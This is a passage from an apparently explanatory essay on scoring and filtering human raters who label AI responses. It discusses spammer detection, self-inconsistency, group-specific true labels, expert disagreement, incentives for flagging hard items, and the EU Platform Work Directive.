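| Typical failure | Hidden difficulty or a bad answer key | Shared mistakes or unequal queues | Too few labels per item or unconnected queues | Too few comparisons per rater or one-off responses |

The choice between inferring labels and using known answers depends mainly on whether the developer can get trustworthy answers. If most raters share the misconception about water and MDMA, all the models that infer labels will tend to favor those raters. A regression that uses a doctor's answers will favor the raters who don't share it. But if the answer key is wrong, the regression will penalize raters who answered correctly.

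When some raters get harder items than others, both Dawid-Skene and a regression with weak controls can misestimate rater quality. A regression with item effects can correct for this using only the items that several raters labeled, as long as difficulty affects all raters equally. The correction is harder for GLAD and item response models, which must infer both the true label and the item's difficulty from the same few votes.

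A developer can combine the two approaches by using the inferred labels as the outcome in a regression, but then has to leave out each rater's own vote when inferring the labels used to score that rater. If the vote is left in, a rater on a panel of three who are each right 65% of the time will match the majority 77% of the time, because the rater's own vote helps to decide the majority.

A randomly assigned block of shared items would keep Dawid-Skene from overrating raters who were given easy items. But an expert needs to answer each shared item only once, however many raters label it, so paying an expert is usually better than inferring the answers from the raters' labels.

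Models that infer the labels are more useful for ordinary work, where several people judge each item and checking every item is impractical. A developer could fit a difficulty model to all of this work, fixing the labels of any gold items at their known values. The developer can then use the randomly assigned block to test the resulting scores, as with value-added estimates.

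## Filtering raters who disagree with the majority

Once a developer has scored every rater, an obvious next step is to delete the lowest scorers' labels. Careless work harms training and is common enough to justify some filtering. In the earlier example, a reward model learned only half the true gap between two responses because 40% of raters answered at random. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which even a little random noise in preferences badly damaged reward models.

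Most rater-quality scores reward agreement, so careful raters with unusual views end up near the bottom along with careless ones. Suppose 100 people rate frank, factually accurate advice about MDMA. Five are spammers, who always click "safe" without doing the work. Of the other 95, 20 call the advice harmful because they object to all advice of this kind. The true share of genuine raters who object is 21%, and the spammers lower it to 20%. The developer then removes the ten raters who agree least with the rest, two of whom are spammers and eight objectors. Only 12 of the remaining 90 raters, or 13%, call the advice harmful, so the filter has increased the error from about 1 percentage point to about 8.

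### Known spammers in two datasets

To find out how often this happens, researchers need data from known spammers, but most developers throw that data away. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the preference datasets used to test RGPO, don't identify spammers.

One of the two is DICES-350, from *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collected many safety ratings per item to study disagreement. In DICES-350, 123 raters judged the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork on a seven-point scale, and its creators marked 40 of them as spammers. Everyone in each dataset answered every item, so differences in item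 difficulty can't explain the scores.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three scores and removed those at the bottom. MACE, a model from 2013, assumes that each item has one true label, as Dawid-Skene does, and that raters sometimes don't try:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ gives label } k \text{ to item } i) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[k = T_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\zeta_{jk}$$

T_i is the true label of item i, and θ_j is rater j's competence, the probability that they deliberately give the true label. Otherwise, they pick label k with probability ζ_jk, regardless of the item. A rater who always clicks "safe" can therefore have a competence of 0 and a ζ of 1 for "safe".

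CrowdTruth scores a rater by multiplying their agreement with other raters by their agreement with the combined answer to each item. Both measures give less weight to ambiguous items. Because the measures are multiplied, dissent lowers a rater's score sharply. A rater with 0.8 on both measures gets 0.64, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

The third score is Cohen's kappa, averaged over all the pairs a rater belongs to:

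$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often two raters agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If two raters each call 80% of items safe, they would agree on 68% by chance, so agreeing on 84% gives them a kappa of 0.5.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how accurately each score sorted raters into spammers and genuine raters. In DICES-350, 104 of the 123 raters are genuine, so removing nobody is already 85% accurate. Removing a genuine rater lowers accuracy as much as removing a spammer raises it, so a filter improves on 85% only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

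On DICES-350, MACE and kappa passed this test as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best when they removed 2% to 4%, or at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data. CrowdTruth quickly became worse than removing no one. On the worker survey, no score ever beat removing no one, so spammers never made up a majority of the people removed.

Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average label after filtering to its average label among genuine raters. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the labels further from those of genuine raters, whichever score they used. Filtering also tended to make the remaining labels more uniform, especially with CrowdTruth.

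The scores did badly partly because they mainly detect random answering, and the spammers' answers weren't unusually random. Most spammers answered much like genuine raters, and the few who stood out were less random, giving nearly the same answer every time. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who answered at random, all three scores identified them reasonably well. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer and the spammers therefore appeared to get nearly everything right.

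Agreement scores can miss this kind of spammer. Suppose 70% of genuine raters would call any given contentious response safe. Two of them chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but someone who always clicks "safe" would agree with them 70% of the time. Kappa should correct for this, since it gives such a rater a score of zero with any genuine rater. It may have failed because the simulated spammers all gave the same answer, and kappa is undefined for two raters who both give the same answer every time.

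The evidence comes from only two datasets, and nobody can be sure who the real spammers were. The datasets' creators identified them from attention checks, records such as timing, and the answers themselves. If raters were marked as spammers partly because their answers varied little, the finding that detectable spammers give unvarying answers is partly circular. Still, both datasets suggest that a developer who uses only the labels should remove very few raters.

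### Inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

It seems fairer to remove raters for contradicting themselves than for contradicting others. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for self-contradiction by using software to pair similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but the paper also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The two figures can't describe the same pairs. According to an earlier draft, only 27% of raters had any inconsistent pairs among the 683, so the median rater's rate there would be zero. The 56.4% probably comes from the paper's robustness checks, which use a pool of 43,933 pairs with an overall inconsistency rate of 54.9%.

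The larger pool probably includes many pairs in which one prompt received different replies. Kirk and colleagues had up to four models answer each opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and up to about 48,000 in total. A participant who gives one model's reply 90 and another's 40 may simply prefer the first reply. The smaller pool has the same problem to a lesser degree, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those came from the same model.

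In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent, and the median rater's rate was 36.7%. These rates also overstate the problem. The 673 pairs come from 100 people rating seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful rater might.

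Some raters contradict themselves in ways that are harder to excuse. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms had three pairs of prompts that made equivalent requests, and 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

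Of the 44 PRISM cases with identical prompts, replies and models, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% to people having no real preference, 32% to people forming a preference on the spot, and 9% to confusion or inattention. They argue that inattention isn't the main explanation, because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and the inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content.

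This evidence is weaker than it sounds because inattention can also vary with content. A rater may pay attention to a question about abortion and click almost anywhere after a greeting. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment, and they put every inconsistent score for a greeting or other generic exchange in the "no real preference" category. Still, inattention and having no real preference call for different remedies. If people have no preference between greetings, the developer should drop the greetings and keep the raters.

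### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. If inconsistent raters are more lenient, their mistakes won't cancel out, and keeping their ratings would make a model more permissive.

For this result, however, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

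$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

Each theme had to contain at least five prompts the rater had scored. A ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to their scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a high ratio may only mean that the rater noticed those differences.

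Differences in threshold alone could produce the 13-point gap. Suppose five prompts about office gossip have danger levels of 0 to 4, and five about weapons have levels of 5 to 9. A strict rater gives 100 to every prompt at level 5 or above, and a lenient rater gives 100 only at level 8 or above. Each gives 0 to the rest.

| Rater | Gossip scores | Weapons scores | Average harm rating | Average inconsistency ratio |
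|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 20 | 0.84 |

Each rater applies their own standard perfectly. The lenient one looks inconsistent because their cutoff falls in the middle of the weapons theme. With milder prompts, the strict rater could look inconsistent instead. Real scores are less extreme than these, but a filter based on this ratio could still remove raters for being lenient.

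Filtering may have reversed fewer harm verdicts than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues reported. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would also flip if the developer dropped half the raters at random.

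Even 11% is a lot of safety labels to change, but the size of the change isn't evidence that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that raters fall along a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so any cutoff would be arbitrary. Since *PluriHarms* covers only US-based raters judging prompts in English, the link between consistency and strictness may not hold for other raters or for judgments of chatbot responses.

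### Giving groups their own true answers

MACE allows only one true label per item, so it can score a difference of opinion as carelessness. Suppose a careful rater belongs to a minority that disagrees with the majority on 20% of items. If there are two labels and MACE treats the majority's answers as true, this rater matches them 80% of the time. Someone who tries on 60% of items and flips a coin on the rest would also match them 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8), so MACE may give the careful rater a competence of about 0.6.

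Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, avoid this by giving each group its own true label for each item:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ gives label } k \text{ to item } i) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[k = T_{i,g(j)}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

Here g(j) is the group that rater j belongs to, and ξ_jk plays the same role as ζ_jk in MACE. The model now compares a minority rater with others in the minority, so that rater's estimated competence can be close to 1. Disagreeing with their own group still lowers a rater's estimated competence.

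Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. The researchers varied how often the two groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. On average, NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older models became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

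These simulations favor NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group shares one opinion, as the model assumes. Members of real groups often disagree, and a rater who disagrees with their own minority group would still look careless.

Small groups also need many more labels per item. With five random raters per item, 33% of items would have no rater from a group that makes up 20% of the pool (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and 59% would have none from a group that makes up 10%. When 10% of answers were spam and the groups disagreed on a fifth of items, five labels per item recovered 92% of true labels for a minority of 30%. Even 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that accuracy for a minority of 10%.

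The bigger difficulty is that the developer has to know which groups matter. Demographic groups are the easiest to record, but Raj found that they explained very little of how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group raters by behavior instead, though they didn't test this. Grouping by behavior would be risky for quality control, because a group of spammers who all click "safe" could get its own set of true labels. NUTMEG also can't detect a misconception shared by a whole group, because it would treat the misconception as that group's true answer.

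Ivey and colleagues also trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by traits such as gender, age, race and education. They measured how well each model predicted the spread of labels from new raters in each group. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than models trained on everyone's raw labels, and even a simple majority vote helped, which supports reducing noise before training. For offensiveness, no method made a significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suspect that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to these groups, such as whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive.

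### Three psychiatrists

A developer might try to avoid these problems by hiring experts and treating their shared opinion as the truth. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to simulated users with mental health problems. After practicing for 90 minutes with the same instructions, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

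The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. Disagreement was generally greatest on the most dangerous subjects. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.60 points from the group's average for responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, and 0.46 points for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest but worrying, because errors about suicide can be fatal.

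The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response was clear about the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. C explained in an interview that a response needed to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and that few did. In a dataset like DICES-350, someone who gives the same answer 92% of the time would look like a spammer. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. When A gave a response a 4, C nearly always gave it a 2, and averaging the two scores would produce a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

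Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had incompatible views of good care that more training couldn't reconcile. On this quality, however, the instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement. They describe a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as having a clear statement of the AI's role. A response with no disclaimer but a sensible referral fits neither description. C arguably followed the wording more closely than A, and a clearer rule might have removed much of the gap.

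The paper also cites C's high harm scores as evidence of a consistently strict outlook, but on its scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C considered the responses less dangerous than the other psychiatrists did. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. Even so, the interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation for C's scores, and a filter based only on the scores would have left out that evidence.

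### Telling carelessness from dissent

A developer can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful dissenter by their disagreement with the majority, but can by using both gold items and repeated items. For example, three raters label responses "harmful" or "safe". The dissenter reads every item but disagrees with the majority on a quarter of them. The guesser shares the majority's views but flips a coin on 40% of items. The clicker always chooses "safe", which is the majority's answer for 80% of ordinary items. In this example, raters who read an item give the label they intend 95% of the time, and half of the gold items are clearly harmful and half clearly safe.

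| Check | Dissenter | Guesser | Clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 72.5% | 77% | 80% |
| Correct on gold items | 95% | 77% | 50% |
| Same answer when an item repeats | 90.5% | 64.6% | 100% |

A filter that ranks raters by agreement would remove the only careful rater first. Repeated items identify the rater who guesses, but give a perfect score to the rater who always clicks the same option. Gold items identify both, although the rater who always clicks the same option would score 80% if the gold items had the same mix of labels as ordinary work.

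The gold items must be cases on which careful people with different views agree. If they include the frank advice about MDMA, raters who object to all such advice will fail because of their opinions. One failed check isn't enough to exclude a rater, because genuine raters sometimes fail for innocent reasons. With 40 gold items, the 18-point gap between the dissenter and the guesser is about 2.4 standard errors.

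Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, ideally in a later session, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to measure consistency reliably. That many repeats may identify a rater who answers at random, but the earlier calculation suggests that about 120 are needed to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time.

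Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence other than the labels, such as how long a rater spends on each item. Someone who judges a 500-word response in two seconds hasn't read it, whichever label they chose. Spending a long time is much weaker evidence that a rater read the response, because they can leave the page open while doing something else.

The pattern of a rater's disagreements also helps distinguish dissenters from guessers. A guesser's disagreements are scattered across topics, while a dissenter's may cluster on one subject and match those of other dissenters item by item. In *PluriHarms*, models tailored to individual raters predicted harm ratings better than models of the consensus, so much of the disagreement there wasn't random. But predictability alone doesn't prove that a rater is careful, because raters who always click the same option are the easiest to predict.

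None of these checks will reliably identify a rater who is careful but uninformed, such as the one who doesn't know about water and MDMA. The developer can explain the danger and ask for the label again. A rater who didn't know will probably change it, while a dissenter will keep it and can say why. This takes too long for everyone, but the developer needs to ask only those raters who rarely agree with the majority or an expert but do well on the other checks.

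## Raters who flag or skip hard cases

Some raters know when they can't judge an item. If the instructions allow it, they can flag the item as too hard, ambiguous or unsafe to label normally. A flag keeps a bad label out of the data and helps the developer identify items that need an expert. But a flag is neither right nor wrong, so it isn't obvious how to count it in an accuracy score.

Suppose raters C, D and E each get 160 clear items and 40 hard ones, and label 144 of the clear items correctly. C guesses on every hard item and gets 20 right. D flags 30 hard items, answers the other 10 and gets 6 right. E flags all 40.

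| Rater | Hard items flagged | Wrong labels | Score if flags count as errors | Score if the developer drops flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 36 | 82% | 82% |
| D | 30 | 20 | 75% | 88% |
| E | 40 | 16 | 72% | 90% |

If flags count as errors, C ranks first despite adding the most wrong labels to the data, and the data doesn't show which of C's labels are guesses. Leaving flagged items out of the score corrects the ranking here, but it lets raters raise their scores by withholding useful labels. A rater who scores 88% can raise that score by flagging items they would get right 80% of the time, and one who flags everything except the 20 easiest items could score 100%.

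### Putting a price on flags

The developer can avoid both problems by deciding what each outcome is worth. For example, a correct label might earn 1 point, a flag 0, and a wrong label −3. If a rater has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. C scores 56 points, D scores 90 and E scores 96. D loses 6 points to E by answering ten hard items with only 60% accuracy. A rater who flags everything scores 0, and one who flags 100 clear items instead of answering them gives up about 60 points.

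If a wrong label loses a rater L points, the cutoff for answering is L/(1 + L). A developer buying labels for a safety filter might choose a large L, while one who can easily get second opinions on every item might choose a small one. Telling raters the cutoff also gives them a common rule for when to answer, so the decision depends less on temperament.

But the total score still mixes a rater's skill with their threshold for flagging. A rater may score poorly because they know little or because they flag too much despite knowing a lot, and these problems need different remedies. The total also depends on how many hard items the rater received.

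### Skill and threshold among radiologists

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia among radiologists who read chest X-rays for the US Veterans Health Administration. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Researchers had usually attributed such gaps to preference, assuming that radiologists saw the same thing in an X-ray and differed only in how readily they called it pneumonia.

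The study relies on quasi-random assignment. Among patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times, which radiologist read the X-ray was close to a matter of chance, so each radiologist's patients should have had about the same rate of pneumonia. Call this rate S. The records also give each radiologist's diagnosis rate P and miss rate F, which is the share of all their patients who went home undiagnosed but got a pneumonia diagnosis within days. Then

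$$\text{cases caught} = S - F, \qquad \text{false alarms} = P - (S - F)$$

both as shares of all patients. If radiologists differed only in threshold, those with a higher P would have a lower F, or at worst the same one, because every extra diagnosis either catches a case or raises a false alarm. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found the opposite. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, and differences in threshold alone can't produce that pattern. Miss rates varied widely too, from 0.2% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to 1.8% for one at the 90th.

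In their model, a radiologist's skill is the correlation between how bad the X-ray looks to them and how ill the patient really is. The threshold is how bad it has to look before they diagnose pneumonia. If one missed case is as harmful as β false alarms, the radiologist should diagnose whenever

$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{X-ray}) > \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

With a β of 7, for example, the cutoff is 12.5%. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A skilled reader finds 12 X-rays suspicious, of which 9 show real cases. A less skilled reader finds 32 suspicious, of which 8 show real cases, and can't tell those 32 apart. Each has a 25% chance of showing pneumonia, which is above the cutoff, so the second reader should diagnose pneumonia in all 32.

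| Reader | Diagnoses | Cases caught | False alarms | Cases missed | Total harm (in false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Less skilled, using the 12.5% cutoff | 32 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 38 |
| Less skilled, limited to 12 diagnoses | 12 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 58 |

Telling the second reader to match the first one's diagnosis rate would do more harm than good. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that radiologists consider misses worse than false alarms, and that less skilled radiologists therefore choose lower thresholds for diagnosis. Variation in skill explained 39% of the variation in their diagnostic decisions. In their model, policies that improved skill did better than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose.

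But caution is useful only from someone who has some idea which cases are doubtful. An X-ray reader who learned nothing from the images would give every patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, which is below the cutoff, and so should diagnose nobody.

### What carries over to raters

A rater who marks a response harmful, or flags it for review, makes the same kind of decision as the radiologist. A rater with a high flag rate may know less than their colleagues and be sensibly flagging the cases they are unsure about, so the rate doesn't show that they are timid or lazy. More training would be better than a limit on flags, which would make them submit wrong labels when they are unsure.

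Two conditions of the study are harder to meet. The first is random assignment, which a developer can get from a randomly assigned block. The second is a way to discover misses. Some patients with undiagnosed pneumonia return to the hospital, but a mislabeled item stays in the training data, so the developer has to pay an expert to look for problems among items that nobody flagged.

Raters may flag an item because it is defective, for example because the prompt is cut off or the instructions contradict each other, or because they can't judge it. Whether an item is defective doesn't depend on who flags it, but a programmer may be right to say "I can't judge this" about a medical question when a nurse would be wrong to. Separate buttons would let the developer check reports of defects against an expert's verdict on the item, and "I can't judge this" flags against the rater's own ability.

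One way to do the latter is to ask for a best guess along with each flag. If D guessed on the 30 flagged items and got 15 right, D's total would be 165 correct out of 200, or 82.5%, which is close to C's 82%. The two would then be about equally skilled, but D would be more useful because the developer would know which 30 labels not to trust. The guesses must not affect D's pay, or D will have a reason to flag less.

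### How raters respond to being scored

Raters who know how a developer scores them can respond in several ways, one of which is to avoid hard items. At 20 cents an item, a rater earns $12 an hour on easy comparisons that take one minute each, but only $2.40 an hour on hard ones that take five. Raters have even less reason to take hard items if those items also lower their scores.

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photo. The effort varied a lot between photos, which had up to 14 faces. Workers became less accurate and missed a larger share of faces as the number rose. The researchers hypothesize, but did not show, that flat pay may also lead people to complete easy items and skip laborious ones.

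Hettiachchi and colleagues tried paying workers according to the effort each photo needed, paying bonuses afterward, splitting up the task, and having workers improve one another's boxes. None of these raised quality. The only standard method that did was visible gold, in which workers see how accurate they were as soon as they answer a gold item. The best version adjusted how often workers were tested and tied warnings and bonuses to their results. It improved box accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline.

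Feedback of this kind can also encourage raters to give the expected answer. Whether a photo contains a face has a correct answer, but on a contentious item, immediate feedback teaches raters which answer the developer wants. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of training examples biased workers' later answers. Scores based on peer agreement create the same pressure, because a rater who thinks a response is dangerous can improve their score by agreeing with a majority that chose "safe".

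The third response is to stop reporting problems. In the best-documented case of discouraging skips, GlobalLogic reportedly told Gemini raters in December 2024 to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. According to Engadget, raters could still skip only prompts that were missing much of their information and harmful content that required special consent forms to evaluate. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the prompt to "someone better". Google answered that raters could still give useful feedback on things like formatting.

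That defense is reasonable for formatting, but for medical accuracy the rule pushes people like D to behave like C. Raters did also have to add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area, which keeps most of the value of a flag if whoever uses the rating reads it. There seems to be no public report of whether anyone read these notes or whether the rule has since changed.

Other reports describe Google contractors who spoke up about working conditions. Fortune (2025) covered a complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers who discussed pay. Levario, a task lead on a team of "super-raters", said that the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after Levario circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Goreja, summarizing reporting by WIRED, wrote that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning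 later that year. Many of them alleged that this was connected to their efforts to raise concerns. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the workers' problems.

These are allegations, and none of them involves a rater punished for flagging an item. They are relevant because someone who thinks they could lose their job for complaining about pay will probably hesitate to tell the same employer that its instructions make no sense. An experiment that changed how flags count toward a score and measured what preference raters did next would provide direct evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

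### Checking a sample of flags

An expert can review a random sample of each rater's flags and decide which were justified. Precision is the share of a rater's flags that the expert upholds. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the rater flagged. If all 40 hard items in the earlier example deserve flags, D has a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%, while C has a recall of zero. A rater who flagged all 40 hard items and 40 clear ones would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%.

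An expert can measure a rater's precision quickly by checking only the flagged items, but measuring recall takes much longer because the expert has to find the items that the rater should have flagged and didn't. Suppose 100 of a rater's 1,000 items deserve a flag, and the rater flags 60 items, 45 of them correctly. The precision is 75% and the recall is 45%. The other 55 problem items are among the 940 that the rater didn't flag. If the expert checks 30 of those 940, there is about a one in six chance of finding no problems, which would make the recall look perfect. Even after 200 checks, the recall estimate has a typical error of about 6 percentage points.

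Checking only precision would save money but teach raters to flag only the most obvious cases. Measuring recall on the shared block is better, since the expert judges each item there once and the verdict applies to every rater who saw it. The expert shouldn't know which items raters flagged, because a flag suggests that something is wrong.

The expert also has a threshold for calling an item ambiguous. If two experts disagree about whether an item is ambiguous, their disagreement is some evidence that it is, and the developer shouldn't count a rater's flag on it as a mistake.

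### Paying raters to skip

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a bonus that gives workers a reason to skip exactly the items where their confidence is below a chosen cutoff T. The bonus depends only on gold items hidden in the work. It starts small, and each gold item multiplies it by 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. With a T of one half, three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer and drops to zero after any mistake.

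The rule works because answering with confidence p multiplies a worker's expected bonus by p/T. Workers can therefore expect to earn more by answering when p is above T and by skipping when p is below T.

Shah and Zhou also prove that no other rule works if the developer adds one mild requirement, which is that someone who gets every attempted gold item wrong receives the minimum. At a confidence of exactly T, a worker has to be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever happens on the other gold items, the payments f must therefore satisfy

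$$T f(\text{right}) + (1-T) f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

Suppose the minimum payment is zero, and a worker gets one gold item wrong and skips the rest. Under the requirement, this worker's payment is zero. By the equation, if the worker had also answered a second item, the average of the payments for a right and a wrong answer would be zero too. Neither payment can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the argument for every other item shows that a single mistake must always reduce the bonus to zero.

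The obvious alternative is to pay for each gold item separately. If a correct answer earns the full amount, a skip earns a fraction T of it and a wrong answer earns nothing, workers again do best by skipping when their confidence is below T. With a T of 75%, this is the earlier points system converted into money. The table compares the two rules for a maximum of 80 cents and ten gold items, assuming the gold items have the same mix of clear and hard cases as the rest of the work.

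| Rater | Average bonus, adding | Average bonus, multiplying | Chance of no bonus, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65.6 cents | 11.0 cents | 86% |
| D | 69.0 cents | 18.2 cents | 65% |
| E | 69.6 cents | 19.9 cents | 57% |
| Flags everything | 60.0 cents | 4.5 cents | 0% |
| Clicks at random | 40.0 cents | 0.1 cents | 99.9% |

The additive rule pays almost as much for flagging everything as for honest work. The multiplicative rule separates the raters much better, but even E gets no bonus more than half the time. Shah and Zhou argue that workers do many small tasks a day, so their luck soon averages out. That may be true of bonuses worth a few cents, but the multiplicative rule would be a harsh way to pay a large part of someone's wages.

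The person who flags everything still earns 4.5 cents, and this is unavoidable. Shah and Zhou prove that if skipping everything pays nothing, a worker who knows nothing has no incentive to skip, because a guess might earn something.

Nine experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the rule on tasks that included labeling images and transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 workers got a fixed payment per correct answer with no option to skip, 35 got the multiplying bonus with a skip button, and 35 got a version in which they also reported how sure they were. Workers with a skip button made far fewer errors on the items they attempted, and the total cost was about the same or lower.

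Skipping also leaves fewer labels, so Shah and Zhou compared majority votes of 3 to 11 workers with and without skipping in the five multiple-choice experiments. The skip version usually had the lower error rate, and in many cases cut errors by half or more.

These results are promising, but they don't show that the payment rule was responsible. The baseline group had neither the bonus nor the skip button, and the button alone might have helped. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people fully understood the rule after a few minutes.

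The rule also requires gold items with a single correct answer, and some must be hard enough that raters need to skip them. Developers have few such items. For choices between two options, T has to be above one half, because a rater's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right. Most importantly, the bonus works only if raters know how sure they should be. The rater who doesn't know about water and MDMA will confidently click "safe" however much skipping pays.

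### Dismissals and appeals

A developer could ignore flags when deciding whether to dismiss a rater. This would protect D and give raters less reason to hide their doubts. The developer wouldn't have to keep paying someone who flags 60% of clear items, since that rater's performance on the shared block would show the problem. The developer could then offer training or different work before considering dismissal. But the protection depends on how the remaining score treats flagged items. If the developer just leaves them out of an accuracy score, raters can again improve their scores by flagging anything doubtful.

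Appeals help with mistakes that statistics can't detect. A rater marked wrong on a gold item may know something that the person who wrote the answer didn't, and one successful appeal can correct the item for everyone who answered it. The reviewer should see the item and the rater's reasons but not the rater's overall score, because a low score would tempt the reviewer to side with the answer key. Noise alone can put many adequate raters near the bottom of a ranking, so a right of appeal matters most just before a dismissal. It does little for raters who are afraid to use it or who never learn which answers counted against them.

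### The EU Platform Work Directive

Some raters in Europe are gaining legal rights of this kind. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), regulates how digital labor platforms use automated systems to manage people. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so the details vary by country.

A service counts as a platform if it operates at least partly at a distance by electronic means, is provided at a customer's request, organizes paid work by individuals, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The work can take place entirely online, so a crowdsourcing site for raters would normally qualify. A conventional outsourcing company is less certain to qualify, because it would have to meet all four conditions. Companies can't avoid the rules by adding a subcontractor, since people who have a contract with an intermediary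 must get the same level of protection.

Raters have these rights if they work in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so someone in Nairobi who rates responses for a European platform doesn't have them. The rules on automated management also cover self-employed people. The directive doesn't cover chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button for free.

For a rater with a quality score, the main rights are:

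- **Disclosure.** The platform has to explain in writing which main factors its automated decisions depend on and how much each one counts. It must do so by the first working day, before relevant changes and on request.
- **A human decision.** Only a person can decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, or make an equally harmful decision.
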